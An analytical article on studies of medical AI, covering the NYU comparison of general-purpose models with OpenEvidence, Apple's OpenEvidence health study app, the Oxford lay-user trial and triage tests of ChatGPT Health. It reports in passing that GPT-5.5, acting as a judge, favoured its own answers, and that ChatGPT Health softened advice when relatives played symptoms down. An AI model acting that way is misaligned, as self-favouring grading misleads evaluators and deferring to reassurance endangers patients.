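The unfavourable paper, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a rival tool from Wolters Kluwer Health, with the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

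According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), the first version of the paper relied only on two public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with fixed scoring rules. MedQA has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and OpenAI's HealthBench scores free-text replies against lists of criteria. An OpenAI model graded the HealthBench answers, and a reviewer objected that this could favour OpenAI's own entry.

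The researchers then replaced the single grader with a panel of three LLMs, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and added a third test. This test used 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians scoring each answer.

EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores on the public benchmarks, and the *Peer Review File* gives the scores on the clinicians' questions.

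| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (500 questions) | Above 89.6% | 97.4% | Above 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| HealthBench (500 items) | 88.0% | 79.3% | 77.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| NYU clinicians' questions (100), out of 4 | 3.54 | 3.62 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Google's AI Overviews, which the researchers included for comparison, scored 3.27, level with OpenEvidence. No system produced significantly more harmful content or hallucinations than the others. OpenEvidence was weakest on clarity, where it averaged 2.84, the lowest of any system. The researchers interpreted this as a problem with communication rather than knowledge.

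### OpenEvidence's reply

The company wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology, as Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. Its strongest argument is that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have been trained on their questions and answers. The NYU researchers concede this, but the general models also did better on the 100 unpublished questions from NYU clinicians.

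OpenEvidence objected to the third test because the NYU researchers had not explained how they chose the questions. UpToDate called the sample limited and "non-reproducible". They have a point, because the researchers released the scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set.

OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked to use its software to power their own medical AI, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the researchers disclosed their relevant interests. They submitted the first version of the paper on 1 December 2025, six months before publication, but Spichak doesn't say when the company refused, so the order of events is unclear. A hospital that runs its own version of GPT does have some stake in the outcome, though a less direct one than a company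 that pays people to evaluate its product.

NOHARM has commercial ties as well. Wu is a paid consultant to Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, and two of the senior authors consult for Google. Those ties would, if anything, have favoured the general models, which did worse.

Independent researchers also have trouble getting access. NYU's team had to type every question into OpenEvidence by hand. Nadler told Palmer that the company will open its software to researchers case by case, and only if it can be "very vocal" in telling them how to do the work properly.

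### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its real questions from users of one of the competing products. Clinicians may well ask OpenEvidence different questions than they ask a general chatbot, and each product may be better suited to the questions it usually gets.

Palmer reports that the NYU questions were short and that those in the study by Feng and colleagues were far longer. This seems inconsistent with the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues print, all of which are one sentence or shorter. The NYU questions may have been even shorter, but outsiders can't check without the full set.

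The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, because both groups also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2 on it. Feng and colleagues had specialists compare answers to HealthBench questions. The specialists preferred OpenEvidence, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly below zero for accuracy. The two studies used different samples and model versions, and they also graded answers differently. At NYU, LLMs scored each answer against fixed criteria, while Feng's specialists chose between two answers.

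The difference in results probably depends more on what the graders had to judge than on whether they were human. Feng and colleagues also had three LLMs judge the physicians' pairs of answers, and these generally put OpenEvidence first too, even though GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers. NYU's physicians, however, put OpenEvidence behind.

NYU's physicians scored the answers for clarity, on which OpenEvidence did badly, but not for sources. Feng's specialists judged sources in two of their five measures and did not score clarity separately. If the NYU score is a plain average, leaving out clarity raises OpenEvidence's score from 3.24 to about 3.37. That closes nearly half the gap to Claude's overall score, though Claude's score might also change without clarity.

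The studies also tested different versions of OpenEvidence in different ways. NYU's researchers used the website in September 2025 and February 2026. Feng and colleagues used direct software access to the version of 15 June 2026, partly to avoid losing text when copying from a web page. Wu and colleagues tried both methods on some clinical tools, and typing the questions by hand gave lower scores every time, though they did most of the hand testing earlier. The NYU method may have lowered OpenEvidence's scores, but it was closer to what doctors see, because they use the website and the app.

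Instructions also affect the results. When Wu and colleagues explicitly asked for complete advice, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, though the clinical tools still did better as a group. Feng and colleagues gave the general models few instructions, as a busy doctor might, so their test didn't show those models at their best.

OpenEvidence probably answered its own users' questions better than the general models of mid-2026 did with little prompting. Based on NOHARM, clinical tools likely also have an advantage on some questions from other sources. It is much less certain how large that advantage is and whether it will last as the general models improve. Adam Rodman, one of NOHARM's senior authors, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases.

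### Darwin's perfect exam score

OpenEvidence also advertises a perfect score on the MedQA exam for its Darwin model, which is built for the most challenging cases, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. The version of OpenEvidence that NYU tested missed about 52 of 500 MedQA questions.

The score shows that Darwin can pick the right option from a list when the question supplies the relevant facts and has one agreed answer. A doctor's question comes without options and often lacks a crucial fact. A multiple-choice test also can't detect omissions, which caused most of the severe errors in NOHARM, and it can't show whether a citation supports the sentence before it.

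A perfect score also doesn't rule out that the questions were in Darwin's training data, which is the company's own complaint about the general models. Nadler has told Palmer that researchers who want access to OpenEvidence must not use multiple-choice benchmarks. He can't reasonably advertise MedQA results when they favor OpenEvidence and dismiss the benchmark otherwise.

Most doctors can't use Darwin, a research preview for institutional partners, research collaborators and academics, so its score does not apply to the everyday service.

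Companies tend to do well in comparisons they run themselves. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) collected 1,315 ratings from physicians who compared its tool, DoxGPT, side by side with OpenEvidence and others. Those who had a preference chose DoxGPT more than twice as often, but in 67 per cent of the ratings the preferred answer was at most a "bit better".

In an older evaluation, *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low and colleagues, 2024), physicians judged answers to 50 questions. They found 24 per cent of OpenEvidence's answers relevant and evidence-based, against 2 to 10 per cent for general models. ChatRWD, which runs new analyses of patient records, reached 58 per cent, but several of the paper's authors worked for its maker, Atropos Health. Every system tested has since changed so much that the figures are only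 of historical interest.

### Clinicians asked and clinicians judged

None of these comparisons followed patients to see whether they did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Nadler says he would welcome studies of readmissions, medical errors and deaths at hospitals that happen to have adopted different tools.

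The comparisons with real questions also tested OpenEvidence only on what clinicians ask. Even the least detailed questions came from people who knew which facts mattered and what to call them. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, examined a decision the public does face, which is how urgently to seek care. As the title indicates, OpenEvidence leaned towards caution. They ran the test because an earlier one had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of true emergencies. Their study was also a structured test rather than a study of people describing their own symptoms.

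Both studies also judged the answers from a clinician's point of view. Feng and colleagues told their LLM judges to treat the user as "a physician, not a patient", and NYU's physicians scored how clear the answers were to clinicians. A cardiologist can give top marks for completeness to a paragraph full of drug names and trial results that a patient would barely understand. Even with doctors as the readers, OpenEvidence had the lowest clarity score in the NYU study.

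Physicians can also correct a flawed answer. If it leaves out a test that the patient needs, a doctor may order the test anyway, but a lay user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Nadler cites this expertise in defending the service, telling Palmer that doctors can judge how far to trust it "because they're experts, because they're doctors". The company says doctors start by asking questions they already know the answers to, which a person worried about a new symptom can't do.

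## How the study app turns a clinical answer into one for the public

Apple and OpenEvidence announced the study at HLTH, a health-technology conference in Las Vegas, as Pifer Parduhn reported in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* (2026). According to Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026), Apple's rivals OpenAI and Anthropic had already built health features into their chatbots, and OpenAI's users send it more than 300 million health questions a week. That is about thirty times as many as OpenEvidence answers. Apple presents its app as research, though it could use the findings in later products.

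ABC News gives the example of a participant who wants to improve their resting heart rate, the number of heartbeats per minute at rest. A lower rate usually goes with better fitness. Apple has described the app's functions but not the order in which they run, so parts of this account of how the app handles the question are inferred.

### The question and the guardrail

The participant can type a question or pick one that the app suggests. A caption in GadgetBond's *Apple launches Health AI Study with OpenEvidence* (2026) describes Apple's pictures of three app screens, one of which offers suggested health questions. Suggestions help people who don't know how to begin. But a suggested question is clearly worded, and the developers probably know that the software handles it well. If many participants tap suggestions, their ratings will show less about how well the app answers roughly worded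 questions such as "heart too fast what do i do".

A participant who asks "How can I improve my resting heart rate?" hasn't said how old they are, what their rate is now, whether it has changed or what medicines they take, all of which a doctor would ask about. Apple calls the tool conversational, so participants can presumably add these details, but Apple doesn't say whether the app ever asks for them.

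The app also has guardrails that direct users to a clinician or another source of help when they ask a worrying question. Apple describes the guardrails as "intended to detect certain concerning questions", but doesn't list those questions, say whether the app still answers them, or report how many the guardrails catch. Technopolis News reports that the app will direct users to "specific providers" when a question concerns a medical issue. This is probably a loose paraphrase, since almost every question to a health app concerns a medical issue.

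The guardrails would presumably let the heart rate question through, but they should stop "My heart has been racing since this morning and I feel faint." An ordinary question is harder to screen when there is a worrying reason behind it. For example, the participant might ask because their resting heart rate has climbed from 62 to 90 in two weeks. An infection, anaemia or an overactive thyroid could cause that, and advice to exercise more would not address any of these. A check of the wording alone would let the question through. If the participant shares heart rate readings, the software could in principle detect the rise, but Apple doesn't say whether the guardrails use such data.

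Stricter guardrails would send more of these people to a doctor, but also many who have nothing wrong and may learn to ignore the warning. Jia and colleagues found OpenEvidence's own service cautious, but Apple's app may not be.

### Adding the participant's own measurements

Participants can choose to share HealthKit data, the health measurements stored on the phone, which Apple says include resting heart rate, activity, sleep and laboratory results. The app can offer only general recommendations without this data, but ABC News reports that someone who shares it and asks about resting heart rate could get advice that reflects their own measurements. For example, a person who averages 78 beats a minute and rarely walks anywhere needs different advice from a runner who averages 52 and may have nothing to improve.

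An iPhone doesn't measure resting heart rate by itself. The readings usually come from a watch or another wearable device, which Apple doesn't require participants to own, so some participants will have no readings to share for this question.

The measurements can also mislead. A heart rate of 52 might belong to a runner or to someone who takes a beta blocker, which slows the heart. Software that has the heart rate but not the prescription could tell the second person that the low rate is a sign of fitness. This mistake may be harder to spot than one in general advice, because an answer that quotes a person's own readings seems to account for their whole situation. Apple wants to study how personal data affect the relevance of answers and people's understanding of them, so it treats the benefit as an open question. Apple doesn't say whether OpenEvidence receives the measurements, a summary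 of them or neither.

### OpenEvidence's answer and Apple's rewriting

OpenEvidence's technology supplies the medical content, presumably through the same kind of search and writing it uses for doctors. Apple names the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *Nature* among the platform's sources. *Nature* belongs to Springer Nature, whose August agreement with OpenEvidence mentioned only physicians. Its inclusion suggests that the study app can use at least some of that publisher's content, although Apple is describing OpenEvidence in general. This particular answer would more likely rest on guidelines and on heart and sports medicine journals than on the three journals Apple names. Apple doesn't say which OpenEvidence model produces the answers or whether participants see the EvidenceGrade letter that shows doctors how strong the evidence is.

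OpenEvidence normally answers in health professionals' language. According to ABC News, Apple says it is using its own technology to turn the research into answers that are easy to understand. But Apple's announcement credits OpenEvidence with the "medically grounded AI technology" and Apple with the "research experience", which suggests that all the AI is OpenEvidence's. The two accounts are compatible if Apple counts the rewriting as part of the research experience. Landi calls OpenEvidence's technology "underlying", which also allows for other technology built on top of it.

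These descriptions fit several arrangements. An Apple model could rewrite a finished OpenEvidence answer without looking at the research again. The rewrite would then keep any mistakes in the original and could add more. An Apple model could instead write the whole answer from the passages that OpenEvidence retrieved, and then the studies in which physicians judged OpenEvidence's writing would have little bearing on the app. Or OpenEvidence's model could write in plain language from the start, with Apple supplying instructions and checks. The reference to Apple's "own technology" makes this last arrangement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

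The study app runs only on iPhones that support Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, some of which work on the phone itself. This requirement may mean that the phone does part of the rewriting, but Apple doesn't give a reason for it.

### How a simpler sentence can drop a qualification

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the answer for a doctor contains this sentence:

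> In previously inactive adults, three months of regular aerobic exercise reduced resting heart rate by a mean of four beats per minute; the trials excluded patients with heart disease and those taking beta blockers.

A plain version might read:

> Regular exercise, such as brisk walking, can lower your resting heart rate by about four beats a minute in three months.

The plain version is easy to read, and everything in it comes from the research, but it omits three qualifications. The original answer was about inactive people, so someone who already runs every morning should expect a smaller effect. Four beats was an average, and some people in the trials improved by more and some not at all. The most serious omission is that the trials excluded people with heart disease. An app user with heart disease can't tell this from the plain version, and may begin a programme that they should have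 discussed with a doctor.

A careful writer could keep the important limits:

> If you haven't been active, regular exercise such as brisk walking may lower your resting heart rate, on average by about four beats a minute over three months. The research did not include people with heart disease or people who take beta blockers, which slow the heart. If either applies to you, talk to your doctor before you start.

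This is still plain English, but it is nearly three times as long as the short version. Any system that rewards short answers will tend to cut the second half. Which limits matter also depends on the reader, and the software may not have information on whether this reader has heart disease.

Apple acknowledges that health tools built on LLMs may give "incomplete or unclear" responses, and cites this as a reason for the research. It has not described a safeguard against this kind of loss. Its announcement doesn't name the model that rewrites the clinical answer, mention any check of the plain answer against the clinical one by software or clinicians, or say whether participants can open the clinical version. Access to that version would help a doctor who wanted to know what the patient's answer was based on.

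### Citations and ratings

Participants see links to peer-reviewed sources with the answer. In the example, the link would open the right trial whichever plain version the app displayed. The short version would probably pass a quick check, because the trial did find a drop of four beats. To find the exclusion that the short version omits, participants would have to read the section on who could take part, in a technical article that may be open only to subscribers. Apple doesn't say whether participants get the full text. If they don't, most of them can see where the claim came from but have no practical way to check it.

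Participants can then rate the answer. Low ratings can help researchers find answers that confuse or annoy people, and with enough ratings they could see which topics tend to score poorly. But someone with heart disease who read the short version would have no reason to give it a low rating, because it was clear, answered the question and linked to a respectable journal. They might well rate it above the longer version, which includes the warning.

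The rating is therefore a poor measure of whether people trust the right answers. John Brownstein, a Harvard Medical School professor and ABC News contributor, told the broadcaster that researchers need to learn whether people trust answers "appropriately". To do that, they would need to compare participants' trust in each answer with a separate judgement of it, for instance from clinicians who review a sample. Apple says it will examine the quality of responses, but doesn't say who will judge it or how.

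### Preparing for a doctor's visit

Apple also wants to find out whether the app can help people prepare for appointments. GadgetBond describes a screen with an AI-generated summary of personal health metrics, and Technopolis News links sharing HealthKit data to preparing for a visit. Apple has not published a full example of such a summary or said whether it is formatted for doctors.

For the participant in the example, a useful summary might give the average resting heart rate for each of the past six months, note that sleep got shorter when the rate rose, and list two or three questions to ask. A doctor could read that in half a minute. The summary would be less useful if it reported every reading, and it could do harm if it attributed the rise to stress when the doctor should be considering a thyroid problem. The readings also don't record symptoms, so a page of numbers might distract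 the doctor from breathlessness that the patient forgot to mention.

Sumbul Desai, who runs health and fitness at Apple, told ABC News that clear information lets people arrive at appointments "more prepared, informed, and confident". Participants in the study can report whether they felt that way. Doctors would also need to help judge whether the appointments went better, and Apple has not mentioned surveying them.

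### Who does what

| Task | Who does it | Where this comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the app and the research | Apple | Apple's announcement |
| Supplying the medical answer | OpenEvidence | Apple's announcement; Landi |
| Making the answer easy to understand | Apple | Apple, as reported by ABC News |
| Detecting worrying questions | Unclear; the guardrails are part of the study app | Apple's announcement |
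| Running the outside cloud service | An unnamed company | Technopolis News |
| Keeping and protecting the study data | Apple, for the data it maintains | Apple's announcement |

Because the work is split this way, results for OpenEvidence don't directly apply to the app. A physician who approves an OpenEvidence answer has not seen the version Apple's technology produces from it. When a participant gets a bad answer, the fault could lie in the search, the clinical text, the rewriting or the use of personal data, and the researchers will need a record of each stage to find it.

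### Where the data go

Technopolis News gives the most detailed account of what happens to a question. Citing Apple, it reports that the data are made anonymous before they reach a secure outside cloud provider, and that OpenEvidence deletes each query and response within 24 hours. Apple's announcement contains neither point. Technopolis News also gets some details slightly wrong. For example, it lists the minimum phone as an iPhone 15, but Apple requires an iPhone 15 Pro. The 24-hour limit is plausible and specific enough that the outlet probably took it from something Apple said, but this report is the only source for it so far.

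If the report is right, the one-day limit applies to OpenEvidence's copy of the question, and Apple may keep its own for longer. Apple refers to "the study data it maintains", and researchers who want to examine the quality of responses need to keep some of them. Quick deletion protects participants if someone breaks into OpenEvidence's systems. But if a participant reports a week later that an answer harmed them, OpenEvidence will have no copy to examine, and any investigation will depend on what Apple kept.

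The promise not to train AI models on study data has better support, because Apple makes it in its own announcement. *Apple launches AI health research app with OpenEvidence* (Gupta, 2026) also attributes the promise to Apple, so it isn't independent confirmation. The promise may not cover every way of using the data to improve a product. For example, Apple could learn from ratings that people dislike long answers and change a model's instructions without training anything on the participants' data.

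For its health studies in general, Apple (2020) has published the *Apple Health Study Apps Privacy Policy*. By its own terms the policy applies to any of the company's health research study apps, but Apple wrote it six years before this one, and each study's consent form overrides it wherever the two conflict. Under the policy:

- A random code replaces the participant's contact details before the data reach Apple's systems. Other members of the study team, such as the lead researcher, may hold data that identify people.
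- Apple may use the coded data to develop health-related products, where the consent form provides for this.
- Apple may disclose data to government authorities, and to others in response to a subpoena or court order.
- Apple may keep and use what it has already collected from a participant who withdraws. Deleting the app does not count as withdrawing.

Coded data differ from anonymous data because somebody may hold the key that connects the code to a name. Even with contact details removed, the questions people type can also identify them. For example, a participant might write that they drive the only school bus in a small town and have just started taking lithium. Neither Apple's announcement nor Technopolis News explains whether the software removes such details from the text before it goes to the cloud provider.

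Apple makes stronger statements about the separate Research app it uses for other studies. It says it can't read participants' contact information and that they can stop sharing data with any study at any time. Those statements don't automatically apply to the AI study, which has its own app. For this study, Apple says participants control whether they share HealthKit data and survey responses. It doesn't say the same about the questions they ask, which the app must process to answer.

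### The design of the study

Participants must be 21 or older, live in the United States and have an iPhone 15 Pro or later with iOS 26 or later. They take part entirely remotely. Enrolment is limited to 200,000 and could end well below that. Technopolis News reports that the study will run for more than 12 months, with monthly surveys, while ABC News calls the surveys "occasional". Apple's announcement doesn't give the study's length or a survey schedule.

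Apple says it will examine what drives trust, the quality of responses, comprehension and everyday health actions. With its announcement, it has not published specific outcome measures for these topics, such as the share of participants who can correctly say, after reading an answer, whether they should see a doctor that week.

The announcement also doesn't name a lead researcher, an ethics board or an entry in a public trial register. Some of this may be in the consent form, which Apple's policy requires participants to sign before they join a study. The policy also refers to an independent institutional review board, the US term for a committee that reviews research on people, so an ethics review very probably took place. Apple has registered at least one comparable project, its earlier and broader study of health signals from its devices. Veeva's *Apple Health Study* lists that project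 as an observational study with the registration number NCT06958523.

Registration would be useful because the study's aims are so broad. With four large subjects, a year or more of data and possibly 200,000 people, researchers will find some favourable results by chance or by choosing among many possible analyses. If a register entry fixes the main outcomes in advance, outsiders can check whether the published results are the ones the researchers set out to measure. An advance plan is also more valuable here than in a university study because Apple has a commercial interest in the results.

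### What volunteers and their reports can show

The study's main advantage over the earlier comparisons of OpenEvidence is that ordinary people will ask about their own health in their own words. Apple's researchers can learn what people ask, where they give up, which answers they rate as unclear and how their use changes over a year.

A larger study is more likely to include rare events. If one participant in 10,000 gets an answer that leads them to put off urgent care, a study of 1,000 people will probably include no such cases, while one of 200,000 would include about 20. The researchers would still need a way to notice them, since those participants may not realise what happened.

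A large sample also makes percentages look very precise. If 200,000 people answered a yes-or-no question and split evenly, the usual margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. But that margin covers only chance variation in a random sample, and the participants will be volunteers with fairly recent and expensive phones, many of them already interested in health or AI. People with little money, poor eyesight or little patience for apps will be underrepresented, and some of them may have the most trouble with a written answer.

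Volunteers also drop out. Suppose 200,000 people enrol, 50,000 complete the last survey, and 40,000 of those (80 per cent) say the answers were easy to understand. The true share among everyone who enrolled could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if all those who stopped responding found the answers confusing, to 95 per cent, if they all found them easy. It is probably far from both extremes, but enrolling more people doesn't narrow the range if the same proportion drops out.

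The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem for any claim about benefits. Apple's announcement describes no group without the app and no random assignment. People are most likely to ask about their resting heart rate when it is unusually high. Suppose someone's rate normally averages 74 beats per minute, reaches 80 during a stressful month, and returns to 74 by itself. The records would show that the rate fell after the person asked the app about it, so the app would appear to have worked. Comparing people who share HealthKit data with people who don't would not solve this, because those who share are likely to differ in other ways, such as owning a watch and already monitoring their health.

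Google and Included Health, a US provider of remote medical care, chose a randomised design for their study of conversational AI. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the AI.

Apple could still randomise what participants see in the app, for example by giving half of them answers with prominent citations and the other half answers with less prominent links, then comparing how much each group trusted the answers. Apple's stated aim is to establish what "drives" trust. Without some such variation, the researchers can report which answers people trusted but will have trouble establishing why. Apple has not said whether it plans any such experiments.

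HealthKit data could offset some of the weakness of surveys. People tend to overstate how much they exercise, and researchers can compare those reports with device records for participants who share their activity data. But no sensor measures comprehension. ICT&health's *Apple and OpenEvidence study AI's role in personal health* (2026) points out that a reader can take a scientifically accurate answer as more definitive than the evidence allows. Such a reader would sincerely report in a survey that they had understood. To detect the error, the app would have to ask what the answer means for them and what they intend to do next, and someone would have to check the reply. Apple says it will study comprehension but has not said whether it will test it this way or simply ask people if the answer was clear.

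## Whether evidence-grounded answers help people without medical training

Doctors do much of the difficult work before they put a question to OpenEvidence. They ask the patient when the problem began, do any examination needed and decide which details belong in the question. They usually have some idea of how urgent the problem is. They can also tell that results from a trial in otherwise healthy 50-year-olds are a poor guide to treating a frail 85-year-old, and they may notice a dose in the answer that looks wrong. A lay user can get the same evidence without this preparation or the training to judge the answer.

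In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji writes that health professionals spend much of their training learning to diagnose patients from disorganised and incomplete information. He expects LLMs to keep improving, but still thinks human clinicians are better at real-world triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial of general chatbots, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The team, based mainly at Oxford, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had fallen ill at home. Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, with illnesses ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung.

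Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each, and participants got credit for naming at least one.

Participants were randomly assigned to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

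The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, so if a third of the LLM users succeeded, about 47 per cent of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Only 43 per cent of all responses gave the right level, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

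The gap between 95 and 35 per cent makes the models look somewhat better than they were. Doctors wrote the scenarios, so the models received a competently taken medical history. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed matched, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models alone chose the right level of care in just 56.3 per cent of cases, and that decision probably matters more to a worried person at home than the name of the disease.

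The participants were also not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone in real pain can answer questions about it that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened to read carefully. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

### Where the conversations went wrong

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found at least one in 66 to 73 per cent of them, depending on the model. So roughly 26 of the 95 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition. At least another 34 were lost when the model mentioned one but the participant didn't include it in the final answer.

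The first loss came largely from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow replies. The models also made mistakes. One gave a participant part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

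Participants had little basis for choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final answers were only slightly better, with 38.7 per cent of the conditions they listed being correct.

ABC News reported that users did badly "when trying to understand dense guidance", but the researchers did not identify dense writing as the cause. They found that models failed to get correct suggestions across to users, and that much of the trouble began before the model had written anything. ABC also left out the control group. The cause matters because plainer language, which Apple says its technology provides, could help with dense guidance but can't make up for symptoms that users never mentioned.

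Command R+ is the closest of the three models to OpenEvidence because it searched for information before answering. Its conversations mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users did no better than the other LLM users. This is only a rough guide to how much a better collection would help, because Command R+ searched the open internet rather than medical journals. The control group's success also suggests that lay people can benefit from a good source, such as the NHS website, whose staff write it for the public.

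The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, more than two years before Apple's study opened. Current models are far more capable and may also ask better questions, but greater medical knowledge alone would not necessarily have changed the result. In several scenarios, the models scored above 80 per cent on related MedQA exam questions, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using them answered correctly.

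### A well-cited answer to the wrong question

Two participants in the Oxford trial had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about. Inconsistency still explains part of the difference, since a severe headache with a stiff neck is worrying even without a sudden onset.

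Retrieval could make such an omission harder to notice. Suppose someone writes to a health app:

> Really bad headache since lunch and the light hurts. What works best for a migraine?

Suppose a person asks how to treat a migraine but doesn't mention that the pain went from nothing to unbearable in under a minute while they were lifting a box. The word "migraine" leads the search to trials of migraine treatments. The answer recommends taking a suitable painkiller early and resting somewhere dark, with links to a guideline and a systematic review. Both sources are real and support every sentence. A system that graded the evidence might well give it an A, because the evidence on treating migraine is strong. But the person may have a bleed around the brain and should be on the way to hospital instead of resting.

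The evidence-grounded answer would pass all the usual checks here, because they compare the answer with its sources and the mistake is in the question. A doctor would ask how quickly the pain reached its worst. The app could ask too, which would do more good than a guardrail that sent everyone with a "really bad headache" to an emergency department.

Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, notes that LLMs often fail to redirect problematic questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues for testing whether an assistant interviews the user before giving advice. Most evaluations currently start with a complete description of the case and score the final answer, so an assistant can do well without asking any questions.

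### Newer assistants and the question of urgency

No trial like the Oxford one seems to have tested the models of 2026 with members of the public. Newer studies mostly give the software written cases, which skips the step where many Oxford participants had trouble. Simulated patients are not a good substitute. When Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

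Written cases can still test how well an assistant judges urgency once somebody has described the problem properly. This matters because people use these tools to decide whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for triage advice to patients, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41 per cent of those who used AI for health information gave this as a major reason.

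The best-known result concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 prompts. The software had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department. It rated 33 of 64 emergency prompts (51.6 per cent) as less urgent than they were.

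Those 64 prompts covered only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack (28 of the 33 errors) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In an additional test of 128 prompts about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery, ChatGPT Health missed none. It therefore seems to recognise textbook emergencies but struggle when the danger depends on how an illness will progress. The evidence does not support the common summary that it misses half of all emergencies.

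Jia and colleagues gave the same cases to OpenEvidence's service for doctors. The results depended heavily on whether the prompt included measurements, such as lab values and vital signs, or only the patient's symptoms and history.

| System | Information in the prompt | Emergencies rated too low | Home-care cases rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Symptoms and history only | 46.9% | 95.3% |
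| ChatGPT Health | With measurements | 56.2% | 34.4% |
| OpenEvidence | Symptoms and history only | 25% | 78.7% |
| OpenEvidence | With measurements | 0% | 57.8% |

OpenEvidence's overall miss rate was 12.5 per cent, but it was 25 per cent when a case included only symptoms, which are usually all a lay user at home can report. The higher rate comes from eight misses in 32 responses, again from two illnesses, so the true figure could be quite different. OpenEvidence also sent most people with minor complaints to a doctor unnecessarily. It gave no level of urgency in 65 of the 960 responses, all for symptom-only cases that needed home or routine care. A doctor who gets such a response can order a test, but a patient may not know what to do next.

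Sharing more data with an app might reduce such errors if it is the right data. The fuller version of the asthma case included a raised carbon dioxide level in the blood, a reading people don't have on their phones during an attack. Extra data can also do harm. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 versions without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, even though the results had no bearing on the danger. Apple invites participants to share laboratory results, so its researchers have good reason to repeat this test on their own app.

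People also repeat what their families tell them, such as "my husband says it's nothing". When a relative or friend in the case played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation more often in borderline cases (13.3 per cent of prompts, against 3.3 per cent). Slightly more than half of those changes were towards less urgent care. OpenEvidence's recommendations did not change significantly, which is a point in its favour for public use.

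The test format may have made some systems look worse than they are. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with the asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose correctly in 0 to 24 per cent of runs when they had to answer with a single letter, and in every run when they could write freely. Two Claude models did not have this problem, and over all the cases a more natural format raised accuracy only from 63.6 to 70.1 per cent. The 51.6 per cent figure for ChatGPT Health is therefore probably too high for ordinary use, and the same doubt applies to the results for OpenEvidence.

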